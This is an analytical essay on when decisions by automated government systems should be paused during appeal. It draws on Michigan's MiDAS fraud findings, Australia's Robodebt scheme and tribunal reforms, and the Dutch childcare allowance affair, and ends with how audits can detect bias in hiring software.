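A reviewer should suspend a decision when p, the chance that it is wrong, is greater than D ÷ (H + D). H is the harm of enforcing a wrong decision, counting only harm that a later refund can't undo, and D is the harm of delaying a correct one. At that threshold, the expected harm of enforcing the decision equals the expected harm of suspending it.

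Suppose the agency stops Ruth's benefit of 600 a month because it thinks she has moved in with a partner, and her appeal takes four months. If the agency is wrong, it will eventually repay the 2,400, but not the costs of an eviction and an expensive loan. If the agency is right and has to keep paying her in the meantime, it will recover only half of the 2,400. Now suppose a tax authority demands 20,000 from a profitable company. If the demand is wrong, the authority will refund the payment with interest, so the lasting harm will be small. If the demand is correct and the company delays payment, there is a 5% chance that the money will be gone.

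| | Benefit cut-off | Tax demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the decision is wrong (p) | 40% | 20% |
| Irreparable harm if it is wrong (H) | 3,000 | 300 |
| Cost of delay if it is correct (D) | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm of enforcing now | 1,200 | 60 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 720 | 800 |
| Better choice | Suspend | Collect |
| Chance of error above which to suspend | 29% | 77% |

The result doesn't depend on whether the decision is about a benefit or a tax. If paying 20,000 would bankrupt the company and cause 30,000 of lasting harm, the expected harm of collecting now would be 6,000, and the authority should wait. Germany's exception for public charges suits the profitable company, while its hardship test is meant to protect a company that could be bankrupted by paying.

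The calculation also treats the chance of error as fixed, although an automatic pause may change who appeals. Suppose that without a pause 100 people challenge a benefit cut-off, 40 of them rightly. Pausing the cut-off for those 100 would prevent 120,000 of harm (40 × 3,000) and cost 72,000 (60 × 1,200), a net gain of 48,000. But if the promise of four more months' money attracts another 60 people whose benefits the agency was right to stop, the share of wrong decisions falls to 25%, below the threshold of 29%. The cost rises to 144,000 (120 × 1,200), so the pause does 24,000 more harm than good.

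A pause might also help people with good cases to appeal when they would otherwise be too busy trying to find food and pay rent. If it brings in 20 of these people as well, the share of wrong decisions rises to 33% and the pause produces a net gain of 36,000. A government that wants to know whether a pause attracts abuse should therefore count the additional successful appeals as well as the unsuccessful ones.

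### Michigan's false fraud findings

All these calculations assume that the person knows there is something to challenge, but many people in Michigan didn't. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that could accuse a person of fraud, find her guilty and collect the money without any official taking part. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors had found it might be missing millions in overpayments.

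MiDAS used fixed rules rather than a statistical model. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. The system compared benefit claims with employers' wage records. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, due within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the software recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. It did the same if she chose certain answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The system could not assess intent, although the accusation depended on it.

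Many discrepancies came from averaging. Suppose a cook earned $5,200 in January, lost his job, and claimed benefits in February and March. His employer reported $5,200 for the quarter, which averages $400 a week over 13 weeks, so he would appear to have been working while he claimed. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar average to recover debts.

After a finding of fraud, MiDAS billed the claimant for the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty, and she had 30 days to appeal. If a claimant didn't appeal, the software sent a demand for payment. If the claimant still didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

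A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations, but the agency also let the software decide alone. Staff who noticed a problem afterwards could do little about it. In a later ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop collection. When people phoned her unit about an appeal, her staff told them to hang up and call a different number.

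The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The US Department of Labor told it the following month that an automated system may not make such findings. The agency's director disagreed, and that November the department formally found that the agency had broken federal rules.

### How many findings were wrong?

The agency began rechecking its decisions under federal pressure. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases the agency reviewed involved no fraud. Most accounts take their 93% error rate for the fully automated findings from these figures.

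The reversal rate was somewhat lower once the agency had finished its review. The final count covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. According to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), MiDAS had resolved 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85% of them. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives about 44,000 reversals overall. Subtracting the automated cases leaves about 9,800 reversals among the 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part, a rate of about 44%. The Associated Press (2017) had reported the same percentage when the agency was halfway through reviewing the cases involving staff.

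The figures don't establish that human involvement halved the error rate. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, and they used the same decision rules as the software. Their involvement could also be slight. An official said a person had decided one case, but the records showed that the software had completed several steps within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A reversal does not always mean that the person was innocent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the reason was that the original finding relied on averaged wages. The federal government had by then disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers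 often didn't. Some of these people may have earned money while claiming benefits, but the agency could no longer prove it.

Even so, the decision rule gives a clear answer for the fully automated cases. With an 85% chance of error, the agency should have waited unless the harm from delaying a correct finding was more than 5.7 times the irreparable harm from enforcing a wrong one (0.85 ÷ 0.15). With a 44% chance, the threshold falls to about 0.8 times. The agency didn't know these error rates when it started collecting, but it could have estimated them by checking a few hundred files.

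### What would a pause have prevented?

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. His case went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, before his protest was resolved, the agency took his tax refund. It declared its findings void in September and later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). A rule against collecting the money until his protest was resolved would have prevented the seizure, if the software had followed it.

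Teddy Broe missed the deadline to appeal. The agency had put its notices in an online account that he no longer used because he had stopped claiming benefits. He wrote to the agency to appeal in April 2015, but it took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected the appeal as late. Suspending collection during an appeal would have helped him only if the rule also covered late appeals.

Kristen Mendyk had moved, and the agency sent its notices to her old address. Between 2014 and 2016 it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She said she didn't learn of the fraud findings until 2017, so a pause that began when she appealed would have come too late. The post office was returning the agency's letters during part of that period, so a simple rule to stop collecting when mail comes back would have given her some protection. But waiting can also delay the collection of money that is owed.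 Mendyk admitted that she had reported her wages incorrectly, though not deliberately, and later agreed to pay $6,793.70.

None of the 62,784 cases in the final review had led to an appeal, which put most of the people involved closer to Mendyk's position than to Bauserman's. Automatically suspending the consequences when someone filed an appeal would therefore not have protected anyone in the roughly 44,000 cases that the agency reversed, unless the rule had encouraged them to appeal. Michigan already gave people 30 days before a finding became final, but this didn't help those who never saw the notice.

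A different trigger could have helped more of them. The agency could have waited until someone confirmed that the person knew about the accusation, or sent unanswered questionnaires to an official instead of treating silence as proof of fraud. Either change would have delayed some correct findings, but it would have protected people without requiring them to act.

Pausing collection would have saved people less money than the number of false findings suggests. In the first 6,872 reversals with staff involvement, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of cases. In many of the others, it had not collected any of the penalty. But Carr also lists foreclosures, repossessed cars and failed credit checks among the consequences, and WKAR reported that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A pause on collection would not have prevented a prosecution or removed the accusation from someone's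 file; the agency would have had to suspend the finding itself.

### Nine years in court

In another federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state eventually agreed to suspend all collection based on the automated findings and to review them. This protected people who had never appealed, but only after years of collection. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified.

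Compensation took longer still. Bauserman sued in September 2015 on behalf of people whose money the agency had taken without a fair hearing. The state argued that he had sued too late because the six-month time limit started with the agency's notices. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the limit started only when the agency took the money. In 2022 the same court held that people could claim damages from the state for this kind of breach of the state constitution.

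The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, as Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records. According to Carr, about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the system had wrongly accused were eligible. The settlement covered those who had paid or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard, as Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains, so people whom MiDAS had falsely accused of fraud but never made to pay got nothing.

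Cahoo's federal case shows the limits of Goldberg. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit appeals court let the claim go ahead on the allegation that MiDAS had ended people's benefits without any real hearing beforehand, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). By 2023 the facts looked different, because the four remaining claimants had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them. The agency took their money or denied them new benefits months or years later.

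In the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the majority held that *Goldberg* didn't settle the four plaintiffs' case because the agency had sent them all notices before they lost anything and had given them 30 days to respond. The court ruled that two of the agency's supervisors were not personally liable because no earlier case had made it clear enough that such notices were unlawful. It did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

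Distinguishing current benefits from past ones makes sense if the aim is to keep people fed while they wait, but taking repayment of old benefits from a low wage can do as much harm as cutting off current ones. The 2023 ruling also relied on notices that had been posted to online accounts or sent to old addresses. *Goldberg* would also have been little help to Mendyk if she could get a hearing only by answering a letter she never received.

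In January 2025 the same court held that a hearing before someone loses property can't exist only on paper. A city had condemned a man's mobile home after an official inspected it, according to *The predeprivation hearing required by due process can't just exist on paper* (2025), a post on a property law blog. The case did not involve software, but people in Broe's position could make a similar argument about notices in accounts they had stopped using.

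### Abuse, lost revenue and new debts

The usual objection to automatic suspension is that people will appeal just to gain time. Screening out weak appeals can reduce this problem. In the earlier example of 160 benefit appeals, 120 of the decisions were correct and the pause produced a net loss of 24,000. Suppose that a reviewer checks each case after a month and ends the pause for 60 people with weak cases and, by mistake, for two with good ones. The cost falls to 90,000, because the agency loses only 300 rather than 1,200 on each of the 60. The pause still prevents 114,000 of harm, for a net gain of 24,000.

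Whoever operates the filter should not rely only on the agency's records. The officer who rechecked Ruth's debt would have called her appeal hopeless, because the software showed 2,700 in March. A filter based only on those records would remove people harmed by a systematic error and keep those with more familiar complaints. The reviewer should at least read the appellant's evidence and ask what the agency did to check the data.

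The objection about lost revenue is mistaken because late payment is not the same as non-payment. If a company pays 20,000 four months late and interest is 6% a year, the delay costs 400, which the authority can charge to the company if it loses. The authority loses more only if the company can no longer pay. Requiring security deals with that risk, but it would exclude many poor people. France's threshold of 4,500 euros is a reasonable compromise, since people with small tax disputes don't have to offer security.

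Having to repay the money after losing is a more serious problem for benefit claimants. If Ruth keeps receiving 600 a month for four months and then loses, she owes 2,400. The payments are in effect an interest-free loan, which she keeps if she wins. An honest person who isn't sure of winning may refuse the loan and go hungry instead. The agency could let her choose how much to receive, limit repayments to 50 a month, and cancel the debt if she had a reasonable case. But each concession makes a weak appeal more attractive, so the law might reserve cancellation for people who gave the tribunal accurate information.

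Deadlines limit the burden on both sides, but the law has to specify what happens when a deadline passes. If the pause ends automatically, the agency can defeat it by working slowly, but if it continues, the claimant gains from every delay. A fair rule would end the pause only when the claimant caused the delay, for instance by failing to attend a hearing without a good reason.

Pausing only part of a decision often avoids the choice between enforcing all of it and enforcing none. The agency could pay Ruth 400 of her 600, enough to cover the rent, and settle the rest after the hearing. A taxpayer could pay the part of a bill she accepts. In Cahoo's case, the penalty made up 80% of the demand, so Michigan could have suspended only the penalty and still recovered the benefit. The state would have risked little by waiting, because it had never paid out the penalty money.

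When many people may have received the same wrong decision, one pause can cover all of them. In 2022 Michigan was trying to recover unemployment benefits that it said people had wrongly received during the pandemic. The agency paused new wage deductions and seizures of state tax refunds in about 398,000 cases, but existing collections could continue, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA temporarily pauses new wage garnishments, state tax refund intercepts* (2022). A judge then ordered the state to stop taking money from anyone whose challenge was still pending, including people who had not joined the lawsuit, according to Michigan Public's *Judge orders state to stop seizing allegedly-overpaid unemployment benefits* (2022). The order did not protect people who had not contested the debt because they missed the letter.

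## Why can a faulty system survive successful appeals?

Ruth Keane's successful appeal didn't stop the agency's software from sending the same wrong notice to other people. In Australia, a department lost hundreds of cases over one method of calculating debts but kept using it.

The scheme was Robodebt, which the government piloted in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits, moved online in September 2016 and ended in June 2020. Emilios Kyrou, the judge who heads the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, describes the earlier process in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024). Officials compared tax records with benefit records, picked out the files with the largest discrepancies, and often asked the person or the employer for details. Under Robodebt, software made the comparison and people had to explain the discrepancy, mostly online. If they didn't answer,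 or their answer didn't satisfy the department, it raised a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee".

### A student's year, averaged

The trouble came from income averaging. Suppose Leo, a student, can claim a benefit of 500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above 300 in a fortnight. He works for ten fortnights over the summer, earning 1,300 in each, and claims nothing. Then he studies for 16 fortnights, earns nothing, claims the benefit and truthfully reports no income. His employer tells the tax office that he earned 13,000 over the year.

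The software divides 13,000 by 26 fortnights and gets 500. It then treats Leo as if he had earned 500 in every fortnight, including those when he was studying.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each summer fortnight | 1,300 | 500 |
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | 500 | 400 |
| Overpayment across 16 fortnights | 0 | 1,600 |
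| Debt with the 10% fee | 0 | 1,760 |

For someone on a steady wage, the average equals the real figure, so averaging creates no false debt. Averaging can also understate what someone owes. If Leo had claimed all year and hidden his summer job, he would have received 5,000 too much, but the software would have calculated an overpayment of only 2,600.

The law tied each fortnight's benefit to that fortnight's income. In December 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Kyrou explains that officials could lawfully use averaging only as a last resort in very rare circumstances, and that nothing justified the fee. Leo could avoid the debt by producing his old payslips, if he had kept them.

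In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) reports that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Terry Carney is a law professor who sat on the tribunal during those years, and his was one of the rulings the department ignored.

### What became of the tribunal's rulings

Appeals went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit cases in two tiers. At the first tier, a member heard the applicant in private, usually without the department present, and the tribunal did not publish its decision. Either side could then ask for a second hearing, where the department had to attend and the tribunal usually published its decision.

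Between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it, so they questioned it in 79% of these cases. In some of the 431, members found only that the department had failed to prove its figure, while in others they held that debts based on averages were unlawful. Carney counts about 210 rulings against the scheme's legality, which seem to be the second group.

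Carney made his own ruling in March 2017. Before deciding, he used a power to make the department answer specific questions of law, and he invited it to the hearing. The department sent written submissions that skipped two of his questions and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful, and nobody from the department came to the hearing. Carney held that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight and therefore could not create a debt.

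The department's lawyers studied the ruling and decided that they had no grounds to challenge it. The department should have either stopped averaging or appealed, but it cancelled the one debt and carried on. It justified this by pointing out that tribunal members did not all agree, but it never told the members hearing later cases what Carney had decided. According to Kyrou, the royal commission that investigated the scheme held that the department's duty to litigate fairly required it to tell them. The head of the department had a legal duty to take account of tribunal decisions, but nobody informed her office of the adverse ones.

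The department could comply with individual rulings at little cost as long as it avoided a public loss. It eventually had to repay or write off 1.75 billion Australian dollars, or about 2,200 per debt. At that average, obeying all 431 rulings one at a time would have cost about 950,000 dollars, whereas a public loss would have put the whole 1.75 billion at risk. Someone in the department recognised this risk in May 2018, recommending against challenging a ruling and warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

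Few people reached the tribunal. People had to go through two internal reviews before they could appeal, and the department sometimes delayed the formal decision they needed to go further. Carney estimates that one debt in 2,000 reached external review. The royal commission counted 545 decisions, which would make it about one in 1,500, though some of them may concern debts outside the 794,000 false ones. Four in five rulings doubted the debt, but even at one in 1,500, those rulings covered only about 0.05% of the false debts.

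The Federal Court finally stopped the scheme after Victoria Legal Aid backed two challenges there. The department wiped the first claimant's debt after she sued, so the court never ruled on it. In the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded, and in November 2019 the court made a public order declaring her debt invalid. Her case depended on the same point of law that Carney had decided 32 months earlier.

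### When the highest court shares the mistake

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and later demanded it back from tens of thousands of them, many of whom it had wrongly treated as fraudsters. These parents could also appeal, but for years the country's highest court for such disputes agreed with the authority. Automation played a limited part, as a risk model picked out some applications for closer checking and officials then decided whether to recover the money.

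The harshest results came from how the authority read the law. Suppose childcare costs a mother 12,000 euros a year, of which the state pays 10,000 and she must pay 2,000. If she could prove that she paid only 1,800, the authority would demand back the whole 10,000, because in its view a parent who hadn't shown that she paid her full share was entitled to nothing.

The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State upheld this all-or-nothing reading because it held that the legislation did not allow a milder one. In October 2019 it reversed its position without waiting for parliament to change the law, and held that the authority could take account of what a parent had paid and reduce the amount it reclaimed. In November 2021 the court published a review of its own rulings in these cases, which concluded that it had kept to the strict reading for too long and could have abandoned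 it earlier.

Unlike in Australia, the court's rulings in the Netherlands were public and the tax authority followed them, but this did not protect the parents. Lower courts also had good reason to follow the rulings, since the highest court could reverse any judge who didn't. A system that applies one ruling to every similar case also applies any mistake in that ruling.

Suppose each tribunal member has a 79% chance of recognizing a faulty method, and three members who judge independently decide by majority. They will reach the right answer about 89% of the time, and if everyone follows their decision, the method is dropped even for people who never appealed. In the other 11% of cases, everyone loses, including people who would have won before a single member. The real risk is higher because judges on a panel share training and habits, and the Dutch court made its mistake repeatedly. A guiding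 decision therefore has to remain open to challenge by the next person who brings a better argument.

### How one ruling can reach other people

Australia replaced its tribunal in October 2024. The Administrative Review Tribunal Act contains several measures that Parliament adopted with Robodebt in mind. The last two rows of the table cover mechanisms outside the Act.

| Mechanism | How it works | What could defeat it |
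|---|---|---|
| Publication | The tribunal must publish a decision if its president considers that it contains a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for policy | Nobody recognises the decision as significant |
| Guidance decisions | A panel of two or three, including the president or a deputy, decides an important issue, and other members must take its decision into account | The agency settles before the panel rules |
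| Reporting of patterns | Senior members tell the president about recurring problems, and the president informs ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body | Too few people appeal for a pattern to show |
| Compulsory attendance | The tribunal can order the department to take part in a first-tier hearing | The tribunal doesn't ask |
| Register of outcomes | The agency records which decisions it lost and why | It counts losses without recording the reasons |
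| Class action | One lawsuit seeks a remedy for everyone affected | The case takes years |

A member must consider a guidance decision on similar facts but may depart from it, unlike a judge bound by a higher court's ruling. This leaves some protection against the Dutch problem. An agency that disagrees with a guidance decision can appeal to the Federal Court, and Kyrou expects that an agency that doesn't will in effect have to comply.

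Publication has begun slowly. Carney counts 104 published social security decisions by the end of July 2025, about 2% of the 4,358 social security cases the tribunal had finalised by the end of June. Outsiders can't check whether the other 98% contain another ruling like Carney's, though 2% may be enough because most benefit disputes depend on one person's facts. Parliament also made second-tier benefit hearings private. Under the old rules, the prospect of a public hearing had worried the department in 2018. Public scrutiny now depends on the tribunal choosing to publish its decisions.

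According to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*, legal assistance groups told Parliament that people without lawyers find first-tier hearings less daunting when the department stays away. Parliament kept absence as the default and let the tribunal order the department to attend when needed. But it also narrowed the duty to help, so an agency that isn't taking part need only do what the Act or the tribunal requires. A tribunal member who doesn't know about an earlier ruling can't order the department to disclose it. Under separate government directions, agencies must still use their best endeavours to assist a tribunal. If the department stayed silent again, as it did in 2017, it would probably still breach its duties, though it could now cite the narrower duty in its defence.

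### Would a register have revealed Robodebt?

Services Australia, which pays benefits, publishes the share of its appealed decisions that the tribunal changes. The old tribunal's first tier changed 23% in 2020–21, 26% in each of the next two years, and 49% in 2023–24. The agency's annual report links the 2023–24 decisions to its former practice of income apportionment, an unlawful way of assigning wages to benefit fortnights. Anyone watching these figures would have known that something was wrong, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman had already published two reports on the practice in 2023.

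Robodebt would not have shown up in that series. The 431 decisions, spread evenly over seven years, come to about 62 a year. Reversing 62 of the 8,831 applications received in 2020–21 would move the overall rate by only 0.7 percentage points. A register can reveal a fault of that size only if someone records the reason for each loss.

Carney reports that the department had not labelled the Robodebt appeals, so to find them for the royal commission, its staff searched debt files by hand for people whose recorded earnings stayed suspiciously constant from one fortnight to the next. There were too many files to do the same for internal reviews. Services Australia still publishes no figures on how many internal reviews it conducts or how they end.

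In 2024, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how four large agencies learn from the tribunal's decisions. Only two had an agency-wide approach, and neither had published it. Some agencies treated appeals as a matter for their lawyers, so the managers who could change a process might never hear about a loss. The ombudsman recommended a quarterly report to senior executives on the themes in tribunal decisions and the rate of reversals. The report should also cover settlements, because an agency that keeps conceding the same point may know that its position is weak.

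Class actions help people who never appealed, as the Michigan settlement helped some of those MiDAS had accused. In Australia, the class action followed the Federal Court's order and secured repayment or cancellation of the debts. In June 2026, six years after the scheme ended, the Federal Court approved a later settlement that added 475 million dollars in compensation. A large payout may discourage the next scheme, but it couldn't have stopped this one early because somebody first had to establish in public that the debts were unlawful.

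### The new tribunal's first reports

Income apportionment was the new tribunal's first test. People often earn wages over a period that overlaps two benefit fortnights, and Services Australia's systems divided the money between the fortnights wrongly. Each mistake was small, but there were at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. In FTXB, a panel led by Kyrou had ruled on how to recalculate the debts, but the department declined to follow the decision.

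Kyrou issued a formal notice of a systemic issue on 16 December 2024, two months after the new tribunal opened. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *President issues first notice of systemic issue* (2024) lists the recipients as the social services minister, the head of the department, the attorney-general and the Administrative Review Council. The Act gives an agency three months to report to the council on what it has done. The department responded, and in June 2025 it agreed to release its letter under freedom of information law with only email addresses and signatures removed (Department of Social Services, 2025).

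Carney praises the tribunal for spotting the problem quickly. The follow-up was less successful, because the council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry.

In 2025 a majority of the Full Federal Court disagreed with the tribunal's panel on how to correct the calculations, and in 2026 the High Court dismissed an appeal against that judgment. So a department that declines to follow a tribunal isn't always wrong about the law. The department announced its disagreement over apportionment and paused recovery of the affected debts while the courts settled the question, whereas it hid its disagreement over Robodebt. A sensible rule would require an agency either to follow a ruling in similar cases or to appeal promptly and stop collecting until the appeal is over. The council has since prepared a statement on how agencies should implement the decisions of courts and tribunals, and Carney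 expects it to help.

A second notice has led to more action. *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (Kyrou, 2025) describes hardship, sometimes severe, among families who receive government assistance. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Systemic issues notices* page attributes this hardship to the automatic use of people's tax refunds to pay off alleged overpayments. This time the council opened an inquiry. By its meeting of 29 July 2026, about ten months after the notice, the government had introduced a bill to deal with parts of the problem (Administrative Review Council, *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026*, 2026). The council was still working on its recommendations.

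The Administrative Review Council was also late with a broader inquiry into how the new arrangements work for benefit claimants. The attorney-general requested the inquiry in March 2025, and the council promised on its *Social Security Inquiry* page to report by 30 June 2026. A month after that date, it was still discussing how to finish the report. The inquiry's questions include whether claimants need two tiers of review and whether the law restricts their access to the guidance panel too much. The council received fifteen submissions from welfare rights groups, lawyers, government agencies and members of the public (Administrative Review Council, 2025).

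### Why the tribunal missed the unlawful cancellations

The tribunal did not find the fault in the Targeted Compliance Framework, the scheme that automatically cancelled the income support of 964 job seekers after the law had changed. Carney treats this as a warning about the reforms, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests because the department paused the main group of cancellations three months before the new tribunal opened. The case still shows how easily a whole class of wrong decisions can go undetected by a merits tribunal, old or new.

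If the 964 job seekers had appealed as rarely as people with Robodebt debts, at one in 2,000, the expected number of appeals would have been about 0.5, with a 62% chance that none reached the tribunal. People who lose their whole income have more reason to appeal. If one in 100 had done so, the tribunal would have received about ten of these cases over two years, while deciding more than 10,000 first-tier benefit cases a year. A member might well have restored a woman's payment because she had been ill, without learning that the software had left no step at which a person could consider her illness.

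The new reporting duty might not have helped. The tribunal describes a systemic issue as a problem that appears across many of its cases. If ten different members each hear one case, they may not recognize a common problem, and if nobody appeals, the tribunal has no case in which to notice it.

People inside the department knew about the problem sooner. Carney relates that the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the department for waiting ten months after recognising the problem before it paused the cancellations. The 2022 legislation had also required a "digital protection framework" for job seekers, which the department had still not introduced more than three years later. Requiring agencies to report suspected legal faults to the ombudsman within days would have been more useful here than any duty on the tribunal. The department planned to restart some paused parts of the scheme on 26 October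 2026, after promising that a person would always take part in decisions on penalties.

### Can an agency still avoid a ruling?

Kyrou believes that the new measures together would stop another Robodebt. Had they been in place, he says, a senior member would have told the president about Carney's ruling in March 2017, and the president would have sent the next such case to the guidance panel. The department would have had to attend, and the tribunal would have had to publish the result.

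He concedes that the department could still have avoided a ruling by offering the applicant everything she wanted, because the panel would then probably have approved the settlement and decided nothing. This is a realistic worry, given what happened to the first Federal Court challenge. Settlements are also common at the second tier, where about half of benefit cases ended by agreement in 2023–24 and only 19% went all the way to a tribunal decision. Most of those agreements presumably suited the applicant, who got her money sooner, but people with the same problem who never hear about them lose out.

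Kyrou answers that the president could warn ministers and refer the issue to the council while the case was still open. But the council can decline to investigate, as it did in March 2025, and ministers may not want to act. By Kyrou's own account, the government went ahead with Robodebt knowing that it might be unlawful, so ministers would have learned little from a private warning. Publicity would have mattered more. The president has to summarise such warnings in an annual report to Parliament, but that could come many months later.

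It would be safer to let the panel answer the legal question even after the parties settle. American courts sometimes do this when a dispute is likely to recur but keeps ending before anyone can rule on it. The applicant would keep her settlement and wouldn't have to take any further part, and the tribunal could appoint a lawyer to argue her side. That would cost money and take up senior members' time, so it makes sense only for a fault that could affect many people.

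Applicants also can't easily tell why the panel has not taken up an issue. *The Guidance and Appeals Panel*, a note by the law firm Moray & Agnew, points out that the president doesn't have to give reasons for refusing to refer a decision to the panel. A sentence or two of explanation could tell the next applicant what was missing. One justification for withholding reasons is that they might seem to prejudge the result, but this applies only when a case is accepted.

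Carney's more basic objection is that all of these measures depend on someone complaining. He says Robodebt issued 20,000 new debts a week, as many as officials had previously raised in a year. That must have been close to the peak, since 794,000 debts over about four years average nearly 4,000 a week. An agency has three months to answer a notice, and in that time the system would issue about 50,000 more debts at the average rate, or 260,000 at the peak rate. Unless the notice also pauses the system, a response that meets the legal deadline is too slow.

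Carney also doubts that better tribunals can change why governments build such systems. Robodebt began as a way to meet a savings target, and officials who had promised the savings had little wish to learn that the savings were unlawful. Cabinet secrecy made the problem easier to ignore because it hid how the scheme worked. The royal commission recommended ending the automatic exemption of cabinet papers from freedom of information law, but the government refused. Carney wants a permanent body that can examine automated systems without waiting for a complaint and force agencies to correct them. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, but it gave too few details for him to judge whether anyone would enforce the framework.

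## What can audits find that individual appeals miss?

Carney wants a body that can examine automated systems without waiting for a complaint. Auditors already work this way, and they can find errors that none of the people affected could have noticed.

### Errors that nobody sees alone

Suppose a warehouse company uses software to screen 2,000 job applicants, half of them women. The software rejects Ana because of an 18-month gap in her work history, when she was caring for her mother. It rejects Ben because he has never worked nights. Both facts are true, and an employer could reasonably care about either, so a reviewer who read only Ana's file or only Ben's would probably let the rejection stand and miss the fault, which is visible only in the totals for all the applicants.

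| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Able to do the job | 500 | 500 |
| Able, but rejected | 200 | 100 |
| Not able, but advanced | 200 | 100 |
| Advanced in total | 500 | 500 |
| Share of able applicants wrongly rejected | 40% | 20% |

The software wrongly rejects able women twice as often as able men. The company could easily miss this too, because equal numbers of women and men advance. The software is worse at identifying which women can do the job than which men can.

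People whom a system wrongly leaves out have even less information on which to base an appeal. If a city uses software to search benefit records for families who need help with heating, and writes only to those the software selects, a family wrongly passed over gets no letter to appeal against. An auditor can find such families by sampling the people the software did not select.

Appeals also miss small losses, like the wrong debts of 90 that cost more to contest than to pay. A New York settlement shows how such losses can add up, although it isn't clear how far software determined the pay. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash agreed in September 2026 to pay $115 million to more than 260,000 workers whom it had allegedly underpaid, paid late or not paid at all. The average is about $440 each, which few of them could have afforded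 to sue over.

### How an audit proceeds

An auditor of the warehouse software would start by drawing applicants at random, whether or not they had complained. Half the applicants are able, so a sample of 400 women and 400 men would include about 200 able people of each sex. The estimated gap in wrongful rejections would be 20 percentage points, plus or minus about nine. With only 40 women and 40 men, the margin would be about 28 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out a gap of zero. Small groups need extra cases, because a random sample of 800 would contain only about 16 people from a group that makes up 2% of applicants.

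Next she has to establish the correct answer for each person in the sample, which is usually the hardest part. For a benefit decision, she can work it out from the law and the payslips. But nobody has seen the rejected applicants work in the warehouse. She could ask experienced supervisors to interview the sample without telling them what the software decided, or the company could offer trial shifts to some rejected applicants. Managers' past ratings of staff would be cheaper, but if those managers underrated women, software that copied their mistakes would look accurate.

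She then compares the error rates of the two groups, counting wrong approvals as well as wrong rejections. Finally, she reruns the software with altered inputs, as in Ruth Keane's loan case, to find what causes the errors. Changing "woman" to "man" on Ana's application might have no effect, because the software may never receive the applicant's sex. Removing the gap might still change the result, and the gap can act as a proxy for sex because women more often take time off to look after relatives.

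Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, automates this test. His program replaces a person's protected characteristics and their known proxies with those of the favoured group, scores the person again, and flags the decision if the result changes. It needs only two scores per person and no access to the model's inner workings, but the auditor has to tell it which facts are proxies. Barach also found that correcting the flagged decisions reduced the gap between groups without closing it, because apparently legitimate qualifications were also partly proxies for group membership.

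### Outputs, records and the model itself

How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the organisation lets her examine. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. With white-box access, she can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers records such as training data, source code, design documents and the results of the organisation's own tests. Applied to the warehouse software, the differences look like this:

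| Access | What the auditor could find out | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | Whether removing a career gap changes the result | Faults that none of her test applications triggers |
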